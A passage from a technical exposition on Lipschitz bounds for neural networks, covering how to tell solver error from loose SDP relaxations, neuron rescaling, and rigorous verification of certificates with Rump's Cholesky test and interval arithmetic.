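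Other disagreements don't look like numerical error. In the smaller 2025 grid, GeoLip's bounds are 2.4 to 2.9 times those of LipSDP-Neuron at every depth. Rounding or early stopping would probably make the ratio grow with depth, as LipDiff's does. The roughly constant ratio suggests that the two programs compute different things.

CPLip is a method by Combettes and Pesquet that involves no SDP, and the 2024 paper credits it with the most accurate bounds on small networks. But its reported values are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's on all 18 networks for which the table gives both. For one hidden layer, the method writes the on-off pattern as $D=\tfrac12(I+R)$ with $\|R\|\le1$, which leads to the bound

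$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\bigr).$$

This can never be less than half the norm product. For the network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, the norm product is 1.020, half of which is 0.510, but the table lists 0.469 for CPLip. A missing factor of two would explain the discrepancy. If so, CPLip was no tighter than LipSDP-Layer, and the reported CPLip values may be below the true Lipschitz constants.

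### Trained networks

There is much less evidence on trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani trained four three-layer networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer on MNIST, to at least 97% accuracy, and allowed 30 minutes per bound. All the methods gave very similar results. With only three layers, neither the greedy choice of multipliers nor the scale of the numbers can do much harm, so these results are little evidence about deep trained networks.

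The 2025 paper used MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and the ELU activation function, which equals its input $v$ when $v$ is positive and $\gamma(e^v-1)$ when $v$ is negative. For a network trained to be robust, with a norm product of 236, local bounds gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the norm product.

These radii depend on the slope ranges, and the rule printed for ELU is wrong. For a neuron whose input $v$ is always negative, the rule gives a fixed slope of $\gamma$, but the actual slope is $\gamma e^v$. With $\gamma=1$ and inputs between $-2$ and $-1$, the rule gives 1, while the actual slope lies between 0.14 and 0.37. The rule for tanh also fails when the range of inputs includes zero. For inputs between $-1$ and 1, it sets both limits to 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1. If the code follows the printed ELU rule, the local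 bounds for the MNIST networks and the large random networks, both of which use ELU, are unproven. The global bounds in the same tables do not use these rules.

Conventional SDP methods require too much computation to run on networks above roughly 10,000 neurons, so the norm product is often the practical alternative for larger trained networks. Chiu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. They measured the share of images for which each method could prove that no change within a set Euclidean length would alter the predicted label. The norm product certified 47.5% in negligible time. Three leading bound-propagation methods, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and BICCOS, certified 2.5%, 5% and 6%, and took up to 289 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% in 73 seconds per image.

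SDP-CROWN avoids a large SDP by solving a small one on paper. Bound propagation replaces the network's score difference with a linear function that is never above it. To do so, it encloses the ball of allowed inputs in a box, whose corners are $\sqrt n$ times farther from the centre than the ball's surface when there are $n$ inputs. Chiu and colleagues work with the ball directly. For a single ReLU layer and a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero, they prove

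$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ge g^\top x-\tfrac12\Bigl(\lambda\rho^2+\tfrac1\lambda\|\phi\|^2\Bigr),\qquad \phi_i=\min(c_i-g_i,\;g_i,\;0),$$

for every $g$ and every $\lambda>0$. The best choice is $\lambda=\|\phi\|/\rho$, which makes the subtracted term $\rho\|\phi\|$. The box would give $\rho\sum_i|\phi_i|$, which can be $\sqrt n$ times larger. Because the inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, an optimiser that stops early still leaves a valid bound. If $\lambda$ is off by a factor of two, the subtracted term is only 25% larger than it needs to be.

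## Telling numerical error from a loose relaxation

A Lipschitz bound can be far above the true constant even when the solver has made no error, because LipSDP's exact optimum is only an upper bound. In that case, a better solver changes nothing. If the solver is at fault, rescaling the weights or solving again may reduce the bound considerably. For a valid bound,

$$\text{true constant}\;\le\;\text{formal constant}\;\le\;\text{LipSDP optimum}\;\le\;\text{reported bound},$$

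where the formal constant also counts slope combinations that no input produces. Relaxation looseness lies between the true constant and the LipSDP optimum, and anything above the optimum is inflation.

### How biases make the relaxation loose

With one weight matrix and one layer of activations, the norm product is almost always exact. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, by Kuang, Xu and colleagues, proves this and then shows how much can go wrong when a second weight matrix follows the activations. The construction uses an even number $d$ of ReLU neurons, with one input and one output:

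$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(-1)^i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_i).$$

All the input weights are 1 and the output weights alternate between $-1$ and 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt d$, so the norm product is $d$.

If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel in pairs, so the output is always zero and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and $-1$, the neurons with negative output weights switch on at $x=-1$ and those with positive output weights switch on at $x=1$. The output has slope $-d/2$ between these points, and the Lipschitz constant is $d/2$.

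The LipSDP optimum for this network is easy to find by hand. By symmetry, all neurons can share one multiplier $\lambda$, and the condition becomes

$$\Delta x^2-\lambda\,\Delta x\sum_i\Delta z_i+\lambda\sum_i\Delta z_i^2-F\Bigl(\sum_i(-1)^i\Delta z_i\Bigr)^2\ge0.$$

If all the outputs $\Delta z_i$ equal $a$, the last term vanishes. The rest is nonnegative for every $\Delta x$ and $a$ only if $\lambda\le4/d$. If the outputs alternate between $a$ and $-a$, and $\Delta x=0$, the expression reduces to $\lambda da^2-Fd^2a^2$, so $F\le\lambda/d$. These two directions have no cross terms, and all others add only positive terms. The best choice is therefore $\lambda=4/d$ and $F=4/d^2$, which gives $L=d/2$.

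LipSDP returns $d/2$ whatever the biases are. This is exact when the biases alternate, but the true constant is 0 when they are equal. Any other valid method that uses only the weights and the slope range must also return at least $d/2$, because both are the same for the two networks. The coupling terms in the flawed LipSDP-Network would have given a bound of 0, which is correct for equal biases but too low for alternating ones.

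The tanh version shows what happens in between. For $m$ pairs of neurons,

$$f_t(x)=m\bigl(\tanh x-\tanh(x+t)\bigr),$$

the LipSDP bound is $m$ for every $t$. The true constant is 0 at $t=0$ and at least $0.58m$ at $t=1$. At $t=0.01$ it is about $0.0077m$, so the bound is 130 times too large. Kuang and colleagues argue that each layer can add a factor of order $d$ in this way, which would make the looseness grow exponentially with depth.

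In another of their examples, the relaxation is loose and the solver may also fail numerically. Let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The LipSDP optimum is $10^6$, the same as the norm product, because the program allows both neurons to have slope 1. The corresponding $F$ is $10^{-12}$, far below a typical solver tolerance, so a solver might well return no bound. After rescaling, it would return $10^6$ accurately, but the bound's relative error would still be infinite.

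### What a tighter program has to contain

The local bounds of Xu and Sivaranjani do depend on the biases, which determine which neurons can switch in a given region. In the ReLU network with all biases equal to 1, every neuron stays on within distance 1 of $x=5$, so all the slopes are known and the local bound is 0. Within distance 1 of $x=-1$, every neuron switches, and the bound goes back to $d/2$. Narrower slope ranges can't improve the bound there, because they don't capture the fact that all the neurons switch at the same input.

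A program that includes this fact has to describe the values that neurons take, which makes the problem much harder. Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (October 2026) propose such a method in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. According to Kuang and colleagues, it wraps an exponential-time algorithm around an SDP to reduce some of the looseness described above. A linear fractional transformation is a standard way in control theory to separate the linear part of a system from the rest. The "two copies" are presumably the network evaluated at each of the two inputs. If so, the program can contain the activations themselves, whereas LipSDP contains only their differences, in which the biases cancel. The exponential running time would probably limit the method to small networks.

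Looseness can also come from describing an activation function badly. MaxMin takes two numbers and outputs the larger and then the smaller. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and it can be written with two ReLUs:

$$\max=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad \min=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

For this form, *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* reports an SDP optimum of $L^2=2$, a bound about 41% too high. The two ReLUs always have opposite inputs, so their slopes between any two points add up to 1. LipSDP does not enforce this and allows any combination of slopes from 0 to 1, including both at 0. Both outputs would then equal $x_2$, and a change in $x_2$ would move the output $\sqrt2$ times as far. The paper replaces the slope inequalities with two facts about MaxMin, that it never increases distances and that it preserves the sum of each pair. The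 program then gives exactly 1.

Kuang and colleagues take a different approach and change the network. A sum of two shifted sines can be rewritten without biases:

$$w_1\sin(x+b_1)+w_2\sin(x+b_2)=A\cos x+B\sin x,$$

where $A=w_1\sin b_1+w_2\sin b_2$ and $B=w_1\cos b_1+w_2\cos b_2$. If the two sines cancel, $A$ and $B$ are both zero, and the norm product drops to zero as well. They train networks built from such pairs while penalising the norm product. On MNIST, with ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100, these networks had the lowest training loss at seven of the limits, although test accuracy was between 98% and 99% for every method they compared. The experiments measure how well the networks fit the data, and they do not establish how close the norm product comes to the true constant.

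### Rescaling one neuron at a time

Part of the norm product's looseness can be removed without an SDP. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha v)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ for positive $\alpha$, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ without changing the network's output. For three weight matrices and positive diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$, this replaces

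$$(W_1,\;W_2,\;W_3)\quad\text{by}\quad(D_1W_1,\;D_2W_2D_1^{-1},\;W_3D_2^{-1}).$$

Rescaling does change the norm product. In the earlier network with two separate paths, multiplying the second neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 lowers the norm product from 100 to 10, the true Lipschitz constant. Rescaling can also increase it, and Kuang and colleagues point out that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large norm product.

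This rescaling doesn't change the optimum of LipSDP-Neuron, because dividing each multiplier by $\alpha^2$ compensates for it exactly. LipSDP-Layer has only one multiplier per layer, so it doesn't allow this adjustment.

For tanh and other activations with slopes between $-1$ and 1, the rescaled weights define a different function, but the product of their norms still bounds the original network's Lipschitz constant. This is because the slopes form a diagonal matrix, which commutes with the diagonal matrix $D$, so the $D^{-1}$ and $D$ on either side of it cancel.

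The best bound obtainable in this way has a close relation to LipSDP. Suppose we assume only that the slopes lie between $-1$ and 1. The slope inequality is then $\Delta v^2-\Delta z^2\ge0$, and the matrix inequality splits into

$$W_1^\top\Lambda_1W_1\preceq I,\qquad W_2^\top\Lambda_2W_2\preceq\Lambda_1,\qquad F\,W_3^\top W_3\preceq\Lambda_2.$$

With $D_i=\Lambda_i^{1/2}$, these conditions mean that the first two rescaled matrices have norm at most 1 and the third has norm at most $1/\sqrt F$. The smallest rescaled norm product is therefore the optimum of LipSDP for slopes between $-1$ and 1. Any further improvement from ordinary LipSDP comes from ruling out negative slopes. Rescaling alone gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the two-path network. It does not improve the bound for the network with alternating output weights, where ruling out negative slopes lowers the bound from $d$ to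 $d/2$.

### Checking the returned point

The first numerical check is to substitute the returned multipliers and $F$ into the LipSDP matrix $M$ and compute its smallest eigenvalue, preferably after rescaling the layers. If the eigenvalue is negative by clearly more than the rounding error, the multipliers do not prove the reported bound. If its magnitude is below the rounding error, the test is inconclusive and requires better scaling or higher precision.

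The last hidden layer allows an even quicker test. A positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entries, so each multiplier $\lambda_j$ in that layer must be at least $F\|w_j\|^2$, where $w_j$ contains neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. If any multiplier is below this limit, the certificate fails.

A clearly positive smallest eigenvalue indicates that the bound is valid but can be improved. For the ReLU network with alternating output weights and $d=100$, the LipSDP optimum is 50. If a solver returns $\lambda=0.02$ for every neuron and $F=0.00015625$, the bound is 80. The smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is then 0.0044, so the bound is valid. Raising $F$ to 0.0002 lowers that eigenvalue to zero and the bound to 70.7. The bound is still above 50 because the multipliers are half as large as they should be, so a zero eigenvalue does not prove that the bound is optimal.

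A wide range of multipliers does not by itself make a bound invalid, but it can also help to locate a fault. If the largest and smallest multipliers in one layer still differ by a factor of $10^8$ after the layers have been rescaled, some neurons may have fixed slopes or no incoming weights, or the neurons may have very different scales. One can cap the largest multipliers and recompute the pivots and $F$. If the bound hardly changes, these multipliers had probably grown along a direction in which the objective is almost flat, and the cap is an improvement. If the bound becomes much larger, it depends on those multipliers, and rescaling individual neurons should reduce their range.

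The strict-feasibility test that Ueda and colleagues used for label verification is no help here, because LipSDP passes it for every network.

### Comparing with other bounds

At any input where the network is differentiable, the spectral norm of its Jacobian is a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. One can compute this norm at many inputs and use gradient ascent to look for larger values. For a local bound, the inputs must lie inside the region. If any value exceeds the reported upper bound by more than rounding error, the upper bound is false. If the largest value is within a few percent of the upper bound, neither numerical error nor a loose relaxation can have raised the upper bound by much. A large gap could come from either one, or from a search that missed the steepest point.

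To separate the two causes, one can also search over slopes directly and ignore the question of whether any input produces them. For a network with three weight matrices, choose diagonal matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$ with entries between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\|W_3S_2W_2S_1W_1\|.$$

Every such value is a lower bound on the formal constant, and so on the LipSDP optimum. In the ReLU network with $d=100$ and equal biases, all input gradients are zero, but the one-hidden-layer formula $\|W_2S_1W_1\|$ gives 50 if we turn on only the neurons with positive output weights. A reported bound of 50 is then optimal for LipSDP, and all of its excess over the true Lipschitz constant comes from the loose relaxation.

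Finding the best slopes is as hard as the original problem, so a poor search may leave a gap even when the solver is accurate. For one hidden layer and a single output, the LipSDP optimum is at most about 1.25 times the formal constant. If the hidden layer is small enough, trying every on-off pattern gives that constant, and a reported bound more than 25.4% above it must exceed the LipSDP optimum.

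The upper bounds also have to come in a certain order. In exact arithmetic,

$$\text{LipSDP-Neuron}\le\text{LipSDP-Layer}\le\text{norm product},$$

and LipSDP-Neuron is also no larger than any neuron-by-neuron rescaled norm product. There is no fixed order between that product and LipSDP-Layer. In the two-path network, the best rescaled product is 10 and LipSDP-Layer gives 50.5, while in the alternating network the values are $d$ and $d/2$.

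If a computed LipSDP-Neuron bound is above the LipSDP-Layer bound, either the neuron bound is inflated or the layer bound is invalid. The eigenvalue check on the layer solution can show which. Any bound above the norm product is inflated, and the norm product can replace it. Bounds just below the norm product may still be badly inflated, as LipDiff's were at 25 layers.

### Solving the program again

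Dividing whole layers by constants changes the exact LipSDP bound by a known factor, and rescaling individual neurons leaves the exact LipSDP-Neuron bound unchanged. If the bounds computed before and after rescaling disagree once any known factor is corrected for, at least one run was inaccurate. The smaller bound is preferable only if its multipliers pass the eigenvalue check, since an invalid solution can give a small bound.

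A second solver is most informative if it uses a different kind of algorithm, for example SCS after MOSEK, but agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right. In Waki's example from polynomial optimisation, four double-precision solvers gave the same wrong answer, and the error showed only in SDPA-GMP, which computes with more digits. For a small network, a stronger test is therefore to solve LipSDP again with more digits and a tighter tolerance. If the bound drops from $10^6$ to 100, the first value was numerically inflated. If it settles at the same large value as the precision rises, that value is probably the LipSDP optimum.

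Testing the software on a program whose optimum is known also helps. The correct solution of the MaxMin program is $L^2=2$, even though the true constant is 1, so a result of 1 would indicate a fault. For small networks, exact methods based on mixed-integer programming or branch and bound can compute the true constant, though their running time can grow exponentially.

The dual solution offers another test. If it satisfies its constraints exactly, it gives a lower limit on the optimal LipSDP bound. For example, if the reported bound is 80 and the lower limit is 78, the reported bound is at most 2.6% above the LipSDP optimum. A dual solution that violates its constraints needs correcting before it can support this conclusion.

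### Adding one layer at a time

If a problem appears only in deep networks, one can solve the program for the first two weight matrices, then the first three, and so on. Let $B_k$ be the exact LipSDP bound for the first $k$. Then

$$B_{k+1}\le\|W_{k+1}\|\,B_k.$$

This holds because the closed-form step from ECLipsE-Fast can extend any certificate for $k$ matrices by one layer, raising the bound by at most a factor of $\|W_{k+1}\|$.

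For example, if the bound is 20 for eight matrices and the ninth has spectral norm 3, the exact bound for all nine is at most 60. A computed value of 500 would mean that the nine-matrix bound is too high or the eight-matrix bound is too low. Growth within this limit is consistent with both an accurate solver and a loose relaxation. Smooth growth is weak evidence of accuracy, as Kočvara's experiments showed.

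Xu and Sivaranjani also extend their program to any run of consecutive layers and to selected inputs and outputs, which helps locate the layer where numerical error starts. The exact bound for the whole network is never larger than the product of the bounds for two consecutive parts. If the computed bound for 20 layers is 900, and valid bounds for the two halves are 15 and 20, their product is 300, so the computed bound is at least three times the exact one.

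### Deciding which fault it is

A bound's validity has to be checked before its tightness. An eigenvalue check is meaningful only if the slope range covers the activation function, the weights are those of the deployed network and the multipliers are diagonal. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts its program to diagonal multipliers because the full-matrix version has counterexamples.

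The ReLU network with $d=100$ shows how the tests work together. Suppose three solver runs return these results:

| Reported bound | Multiplier | Smallest eigenvalue of $M$ | Best choice of slopes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.04 | $-0.071$ | 50 | Invalid |
| 80 | 0.02 | $0.0044$ | 50 | Valid but inflated |
| 50 | 0.04 | $0$ | 50 | LipSDP optimum |

With alternating biases, an input gradient of 50 disproves the bound of 30. With equal biases, the true constant is 0, so the bound happens to hold and no input gradient can disprove it. $M$ fails the eigenvalue check in both cases because it does not depend on the biases. Someone who checked only gradients would conclude that the second network's bound was valid but loose.

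The input gradients are useful again for checking the bound of 50. If they also reach 50, the bound is exact. If they stay near zero, either the bound is very loose or the search has missed a steep region. In this network we can see from the biases that the neurons cancel, but a trained network usually can't be checked this way.

The evidence is often incomplete. A bound may pass the eigenvalue check and stay the same after rescaling and in higher precision, even though the largest slope found is only half the bound. Looseness is then the more likely explanation, since numerical errors would probably have changed between runs, and a reasonable next step is to try a local bound or a tighter program. If the bound changes noticeably between runs, fixing the scaling first makes sense, because the size of the looseness is still unknown.

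### A three-layer MNIST network

Kuang and colleagues report one comparison on a trained network that is detailed enough to test this reasoning. The network is the earlier MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. They trained it until it reached at least 97% test accuracy and computed three upper bounds:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 26.78 | not reported |
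| Norm product after neuron-by-neuron rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE, solved with SCS | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

For the rescaled bound, they used a quasi-Newton optimiser to adjust 200 scaling factors, one for each hidden neuron, and minimise the product of the three spectral norms. Any positive scaling factors give a valid bound, so this one holds even if the optimiser didn't converge. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 21.94, apart from rounding error in the norms.

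The ECLipsE bound is below the norm product, as it should be, so there is no sign of the gross inflation seen in LipDiff. If it is valid, the true constant is at most 17.88, and the rescaled norm product is at least 23% too high. Since the best rescaled product is the LipSDP optimum for slopes between $-1$ and 1, most or all of that 23% would come from allowing negative slopes. (Some of it could also come from an optimiser that stopped early.)

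The reported numbers do not prove that 17.88 is valid, because both pivots must be positive definite and Kuang and colleagues do not report the pivots' eigenvalues. An error in SCS's objective value would not affect validity. A serious numerical fault seems unlikely because the network is shallow, its weights are moderate and the solver tolerance is tight, but checking the two $100\times100$ matrices would take only a fraction of a second.

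It is also unknown how far 17.88 is above the LipSDP optimum. They did not try a second solver or run LipSDP, which they expected to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Even with an exact solver, ECLipsE's greedy choice of multipliers could leave its bound above the optimum.

These three bounds also can't measure how loose the relaxation is, because all of them are upper bounds and the true constant could be 17 or 5. The largest Jacobian norm over the test images would narrow this down. If it were 15, the bound of 17.88 would be at most about 19% too high, whatever the cause. If it were 5, the question would remain open, and a natural next test would be a search over free slopes. If that search found 16, solver error and the greedy choice of multipliers together could have raised the bound by at most 12%. The gap between 5 and 16 would then come from slope combinations that the gradient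 search had not found or that no input can produce.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that optimal diagonal scaling accounts for more than half of the SDP's tightness. Rescaling lowers the norm product by 4.84 and ECLipsE lowers it by 8.90, so the share is 54% in absolute terms. It is 49% when measured by ratios, which suit a product of norms better, and would be smaller if full LipSDP gave a bound below ECLipsE's 17.88. Kuang and colleagues add that the gap between the SDP bounds and the rescaled norm product almost vanishes in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures for these. For a network like this one, half a minute of rescaling gives a safe reference value, and any SDP bound above 21.94 would be a reason to check the solver.

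## Turning a solver's output into a checked bound

The multipliers are the only numbers in a LipSDP solver's output that are hard to find. A short calculation then gives the best $F$ they support. It is therefore safest to discard the solver's $F$, recompute it from the multipliers, and prove that the result satisfies the matrix inequality despite rounding.

### Recomputing the bound from the multipliers

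If the multipliers make every pivot positive definite, the smallest Lipschitz bound they can prove is

$$L=\sqrt{\sigma_{\max}\bigl(W_NM_{N-1}^{-1}W_N^\top\bigr)},$$

as Xu and Sivaranjani show. This agrees with the earlier formula for $1/F$, but the matrix is now symmetric and has only one row per output, so for a digit classifier it is $10\times10$.

In the earlier examples of the two-weight network with both weights at 100, one solver reported an invalid bound of 8,165 and another reported an inflated bound of 20,000. Both had found the multiplier $\lambda=0.0002$. The pivot is then $0.0002-0.0001=0.0001$, and the formula gives $L=\sqrt{10^4/10^{-4}}=10{,}000$, the true constant. With the poorer multiplier $\lambda=0.00012$, the solver reported a bound of 10,541, which was valid but unproven. Recomputing the bound from that multiplier gives 10,911, which is proven.

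In this network, the recomputed bound depends only weakly on the multiplier. A relative error of $\delta$ in $\lambda$ raises $L$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$, so a 10% error raises it by 0.5%. Other networks are more sensitive. In the ReLU network with alternating output weights and $d=100$ neurons, the best multiplier is 0.04, and at that value the pivot has a zero eigenvalue in the direction where all neurons change equally. The output weights cancel in this direction, so the bound of 50 is correct, but the formula can't be used because the pivot has no inverse. If the solver returns 0.0404, the eigenvalue is about $-0.0004$ and the multipliers don't prove any bound.

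Mixing in some safer multipliers solves this problem. The closed form of ECLipsE-Fast always gives multipliers that make the matrix positive definite when $F=0$. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix is $h>0$, while the solver's multipliers give one of at least $-\varepsilon$. The matrix depends linearly on the multipliers, so a mixture with a share $t$ of the safe ones and $1-t$ of the solver's has a smallest eigenvalue of at least

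$$th-(1-t)\varepsilon,$$

which is positive as soon as $t>\varepsilon/(h+\varepsilon)$. In the example, the safe multiplier is 0.02. A mixture with $t=0.05$ gives $\lambda=0.03938$ and a bound of 50.4, less than 1% above the optimum. Mixing also lifts multipliers that the solver has left at zero or very slightly below it.

A solver that minimises $\rho=L^2$ with $\rho$ in the first block returns multipliers that are $\rho$ times too large for the formula, so one divides them by $\rho$ before applying it.

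### Testing each layer and falling back

A method that chooses the multipliers one layer at a time can catch a bad solution before it affects later layers. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Xu and Sivaranjani's method for local bounds, has an accurate variant with one multiplier per neuron, a fast variant with one per layer, and a closed form that needs no solver. After the accurate variant solves its small SDP at a layer, the program tests the matrix inequality with the returned multipliers. If the test fails, the program runs the fast variant and the closed form on that layer and keeps the result with the larger $c_i$, the quantity the SDP maximises. If the fast variant's solution also fails its test, the program uses the closed form. If the program starts with the fast variant, the closed form is the only fallback.

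The paper describes the test in two ways. The text applies it to the whole block matrix of the small SDP, which contains $c_i$. The pseudocode applies it to a matrix $X_i$, which is the pivot $M_i$ plus a term that depends on the next layer's multipliers. Those multipliers have not been computed yet, so the code presumably checks $M_i$. That is the right matrix to test, because the next layer uses the inverse of $M_i$ to determine which neurons can switch. The matrices $X_i$ and $M_i$ are equal if every slope range in the next layer starts at zero.

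The comparison between the two fallbacks is not quite fair. The fast variant's $c_i$ comes from a program that leaves out the neurons with fixed slopes, while the closed form's value counts every neuron. The method may therefore keep the worse of the two candidates. This cannot invalidate the final bound, which depends only on the multipliers, but it can loosen it. Computing

$$c_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}(W_{i+1}M_i^{-1}W_{i+1}^\top)}$$

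from each candidate's own pivot would give a fair comparison for the price of two small eigenvalue calculations.

### When the closed form can fail

Xu and Sivaranjani do not test the closed form because, they write, it "does not suffer numerical issues and always yields a valid solution". This is nearly true when the closed form handles every layer, since each pivot then has a condition number of at most 2, so inverting it is safe. When the closed form is a fallback, however, it has to invert a pivot left by another variant, and that pivot can be badly conditioned.

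Suppose the previous pivot is a $2\times2$ matrix with eigenvalues $1$ and $10^{-16}$, in directions that mix the two neurons, and rounding raises the smaller eigenvalue to $3\times10^{-16}$. Let the next weight matrix be the identity. The closed form should use $b_i=10^{16}$ but computes about $3.3\times10^{15}$, and it sets the multiplier to $2/b_i=6\times10^{-16}$. In the affected direction, the true new pivot is

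$$6\times10^{-16}-\tfrac14\,(6\times10^{-16})^2\times10^{16}=-3\times10^{-16}.$$

So the multipliers are not a certificate. A test of the computed pivot would still pass, because the program calculates the pivot with the same faulty inverse and gets $+3\times10^{-16}$.

This example needs a condition number near $10^{16}$. At $10^8$, the same rounding would change the small eigenvalue by about one part in $10^8$, and the closed form tolerates an error of almost a factor of two. Rescaling the layers and capping the multipliers make such extreme pivots unlikely but not impossible. For a strict proof, it is better to use the full LipSDP matrix, whose entries are simple products of weights and multipliers, with no inverses.

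### A Cholesky test that allows for rounding

The Cholesky factorisation writes a symmetric matrix $A$ as $R^\top R$, where $R$ is upper triangular. It works column by column and takes one square root for each. In exact arithmetic, the numbers under the roots are all positive if and only if $A$ is positive definite. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can push a slightly negative number above zero, so a successful factorisation does not prove that $A$ is positive definite.

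Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, turns this into a proof by bounding the effect of rounding in advance. If the factorisation of an $n\times n$ matrix runs to completion, its smallest eigenvalue is greater than $-c$, where

$$c=\frac{\gamma_{n+1}}{1-\gamma_{n+1}}\operatorname{tr}(A)+\text{a tiny term for underflow},\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{ku}{1-ku},$$

and $u=2^{-53}$ in double precision. The test subtracts $c$ from every diagonal entry of $A$, rounding downwards, and factorises the result. If this succeeds, the shifted matrix has no eigenvalue at or below $-c$, so $A$ itself has none at or below zero. Any standard library routine for the Cholesky factorisation will do, provided the hardware follows the usual floating-point rules.

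For the rescaled chain with four weights of 10, the matrix has four rows and a trace of 6 at the optimum, so $c\approx5\times1.1\times10^{-16}\times6=3.3\times10^{-15}$. The matrix has a zero eigenvalue at the optimum, so the test cannot succeed there. Rump points out that proving a singular matrix positive semidefinite is an ill-posed problem. But lowering $\hat F$ from 1 to $1-10^{-13}$ raises the smallest eigenvalue to about $2.5\times10^{-14}$, and the test then succeeds. The proven Lipschitz bound is 10,000 plus about $5\times10^{-10}$.

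This suggests computing $L$ from the multipliers in ordinary arithmetic, raising it by perhaps one part in a million, setting $F=1/L^2$ and applying Rump's test to the full matrix. If the test fails, one can raise $L$ a little more and repeat. The first steps can use ordinary arithmetic because the final test proves the result without relying on their accuracy.

The plain test can still fail because of poor scaling. For nine weights of 10 without rescaling, $c$ is about $10^{-15}$, but the smallest eigenvalue is at most $10^{-16}$ even with $F=0$, so the test fails for every $F$. Rump's published routine largely avoids this. If the diagonal entries differ enough in size, it first multiplies each row and the matching column by a power of two that brings the diagonal entry to between 0.25 and 1. This is a congruence, like dividing out the scale of each layer, but it scales each neuron separately.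 With this scaling, an $F$ one part in $10^{11}$ below the optimum passes the test.

For the network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, if the rescaled multipliers are about 2, the trace is about 1,784 and $c$ is about $2.5\times10^{-10}$. Rump also gives a sharper constant that accounts for zeros in the matrix by replacing $n+1$ in each column with the number of places from the first nonzero entry down to the diagonal, plus a small constant. The LipSDP matrix is zero outside three diagonals of blocks, so this lowers $c$ to about $3\times10^{-11}$. Both values are well below a typical solver tolerance of $10^{-8}$.

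The test requires one Cholesky factorisation, which takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations for a full matrix. For 10,000 hidden neurons, this takes about half a minute on a computer that does ten billion operations per second. A routine that uses the block structure needs about $\tfrac73m^3$ operations per layer of $m$ neurons, so it would finish ten layers of 1,000 neurons in two to three seconds. An interior-point solver factorises matrices at every iteration, so the check adds very little time for any network small enough for its semidefinite program to be solved.

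Rump's theorem also gives the guaranteed eigenvalue bound needed to correct for a negative eigenvalue. If the factorisation of $M+sI$ succeeds for some small $s$, no eigenvalue of $M$ is below $-(s+c)$, where $c$ is the constant for $M+sI$.

The converse test adds a suitable constant to the diagonal. If the factorisation still breaks down, the original matrix must have a negative eigenvalue. Together, the two tests prove that the certificate is valid, prove that it fails, or leave a case close to the boundary undecided. A proven failure means only that these multipliers do not certify this $F$.

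### Intervals and fractions

Rump's test applies to the matrix stored in memory, which may differ slightly from the exact LipSDP matrix because assembling it involves rounding. His interval version accounts for this difference. If every entry is known to within some radius and the matrix of radii has norm at most $r$, one subtracts $c+r$ from the diagonal instead of $c$. A successful factorisation then proves that every symmetric matrix within those radii is positive definite. The test can fail even when all of these matrices are positive definite, which is to be expected because an exact test for interval matrices is NP-hard.

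Much of the assembly error is avoidable. Networks usually store their weights in single precision, with 24 significant bits. Any multipliers that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound, so one can round them to 24 bits too. The product of a weight and a multiplier then has at most 48 bits and fits exactly into a double-precision number, which has 53. Only the term $F\,W_N^\top W_N$ in the last block still needs a radius.

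Interval arithmetic replaces each number by a lower and an upper limit and rounds outwards at every step. Rump (2010), a review of verification methods, covers it as a basic tool and discusses how verification can go wrong. Applying it directly to the pivot recursion tends to give very wide intervals. In the two-weight network, let $\lambda$ lie between 0.00019 and 0.00021. The pivot $\lambda-2{,}500\lambda^2$ then lies between 0.00009975 and 0.0001. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $\lambda$ as independent and returns the range from 0.00007975 to 0.00011975, which is 160 times as wide. In a deep network, this widening recurs at each layer, with a matrix inverse in between. Rump's test avoids the growth by doing the whole factorisation in ordinary arithmetic and adding a single allowance for all the errors.

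Local Lipschitz bounds need reliable inverses at intermediate steps, because the method uses them to decide which neurons have a fixed slope. For each neuron, this requires solving a linear system whose matrix is the previous pivot and bounding the error of the solution. Rump and Ogita (2006), in *Super-Fast Validated Solution of Linear Systems*, give a fast method for such systems when the matrix is symmetric positive definite, as it is here.

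Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding. With $\lambda=1/5000$, the pivot of the two-weight network is $1/5000-1/10000=1/10000$, and $L^2=10^8$ exactly. But for larger matrices, elimination in fractions soon produces very large numbers. If the entries of the 1,284-row matrix are 48-bit integers after a common scaling, its determinant can have about 68,000 bits, or about 20,000 decimal digits.

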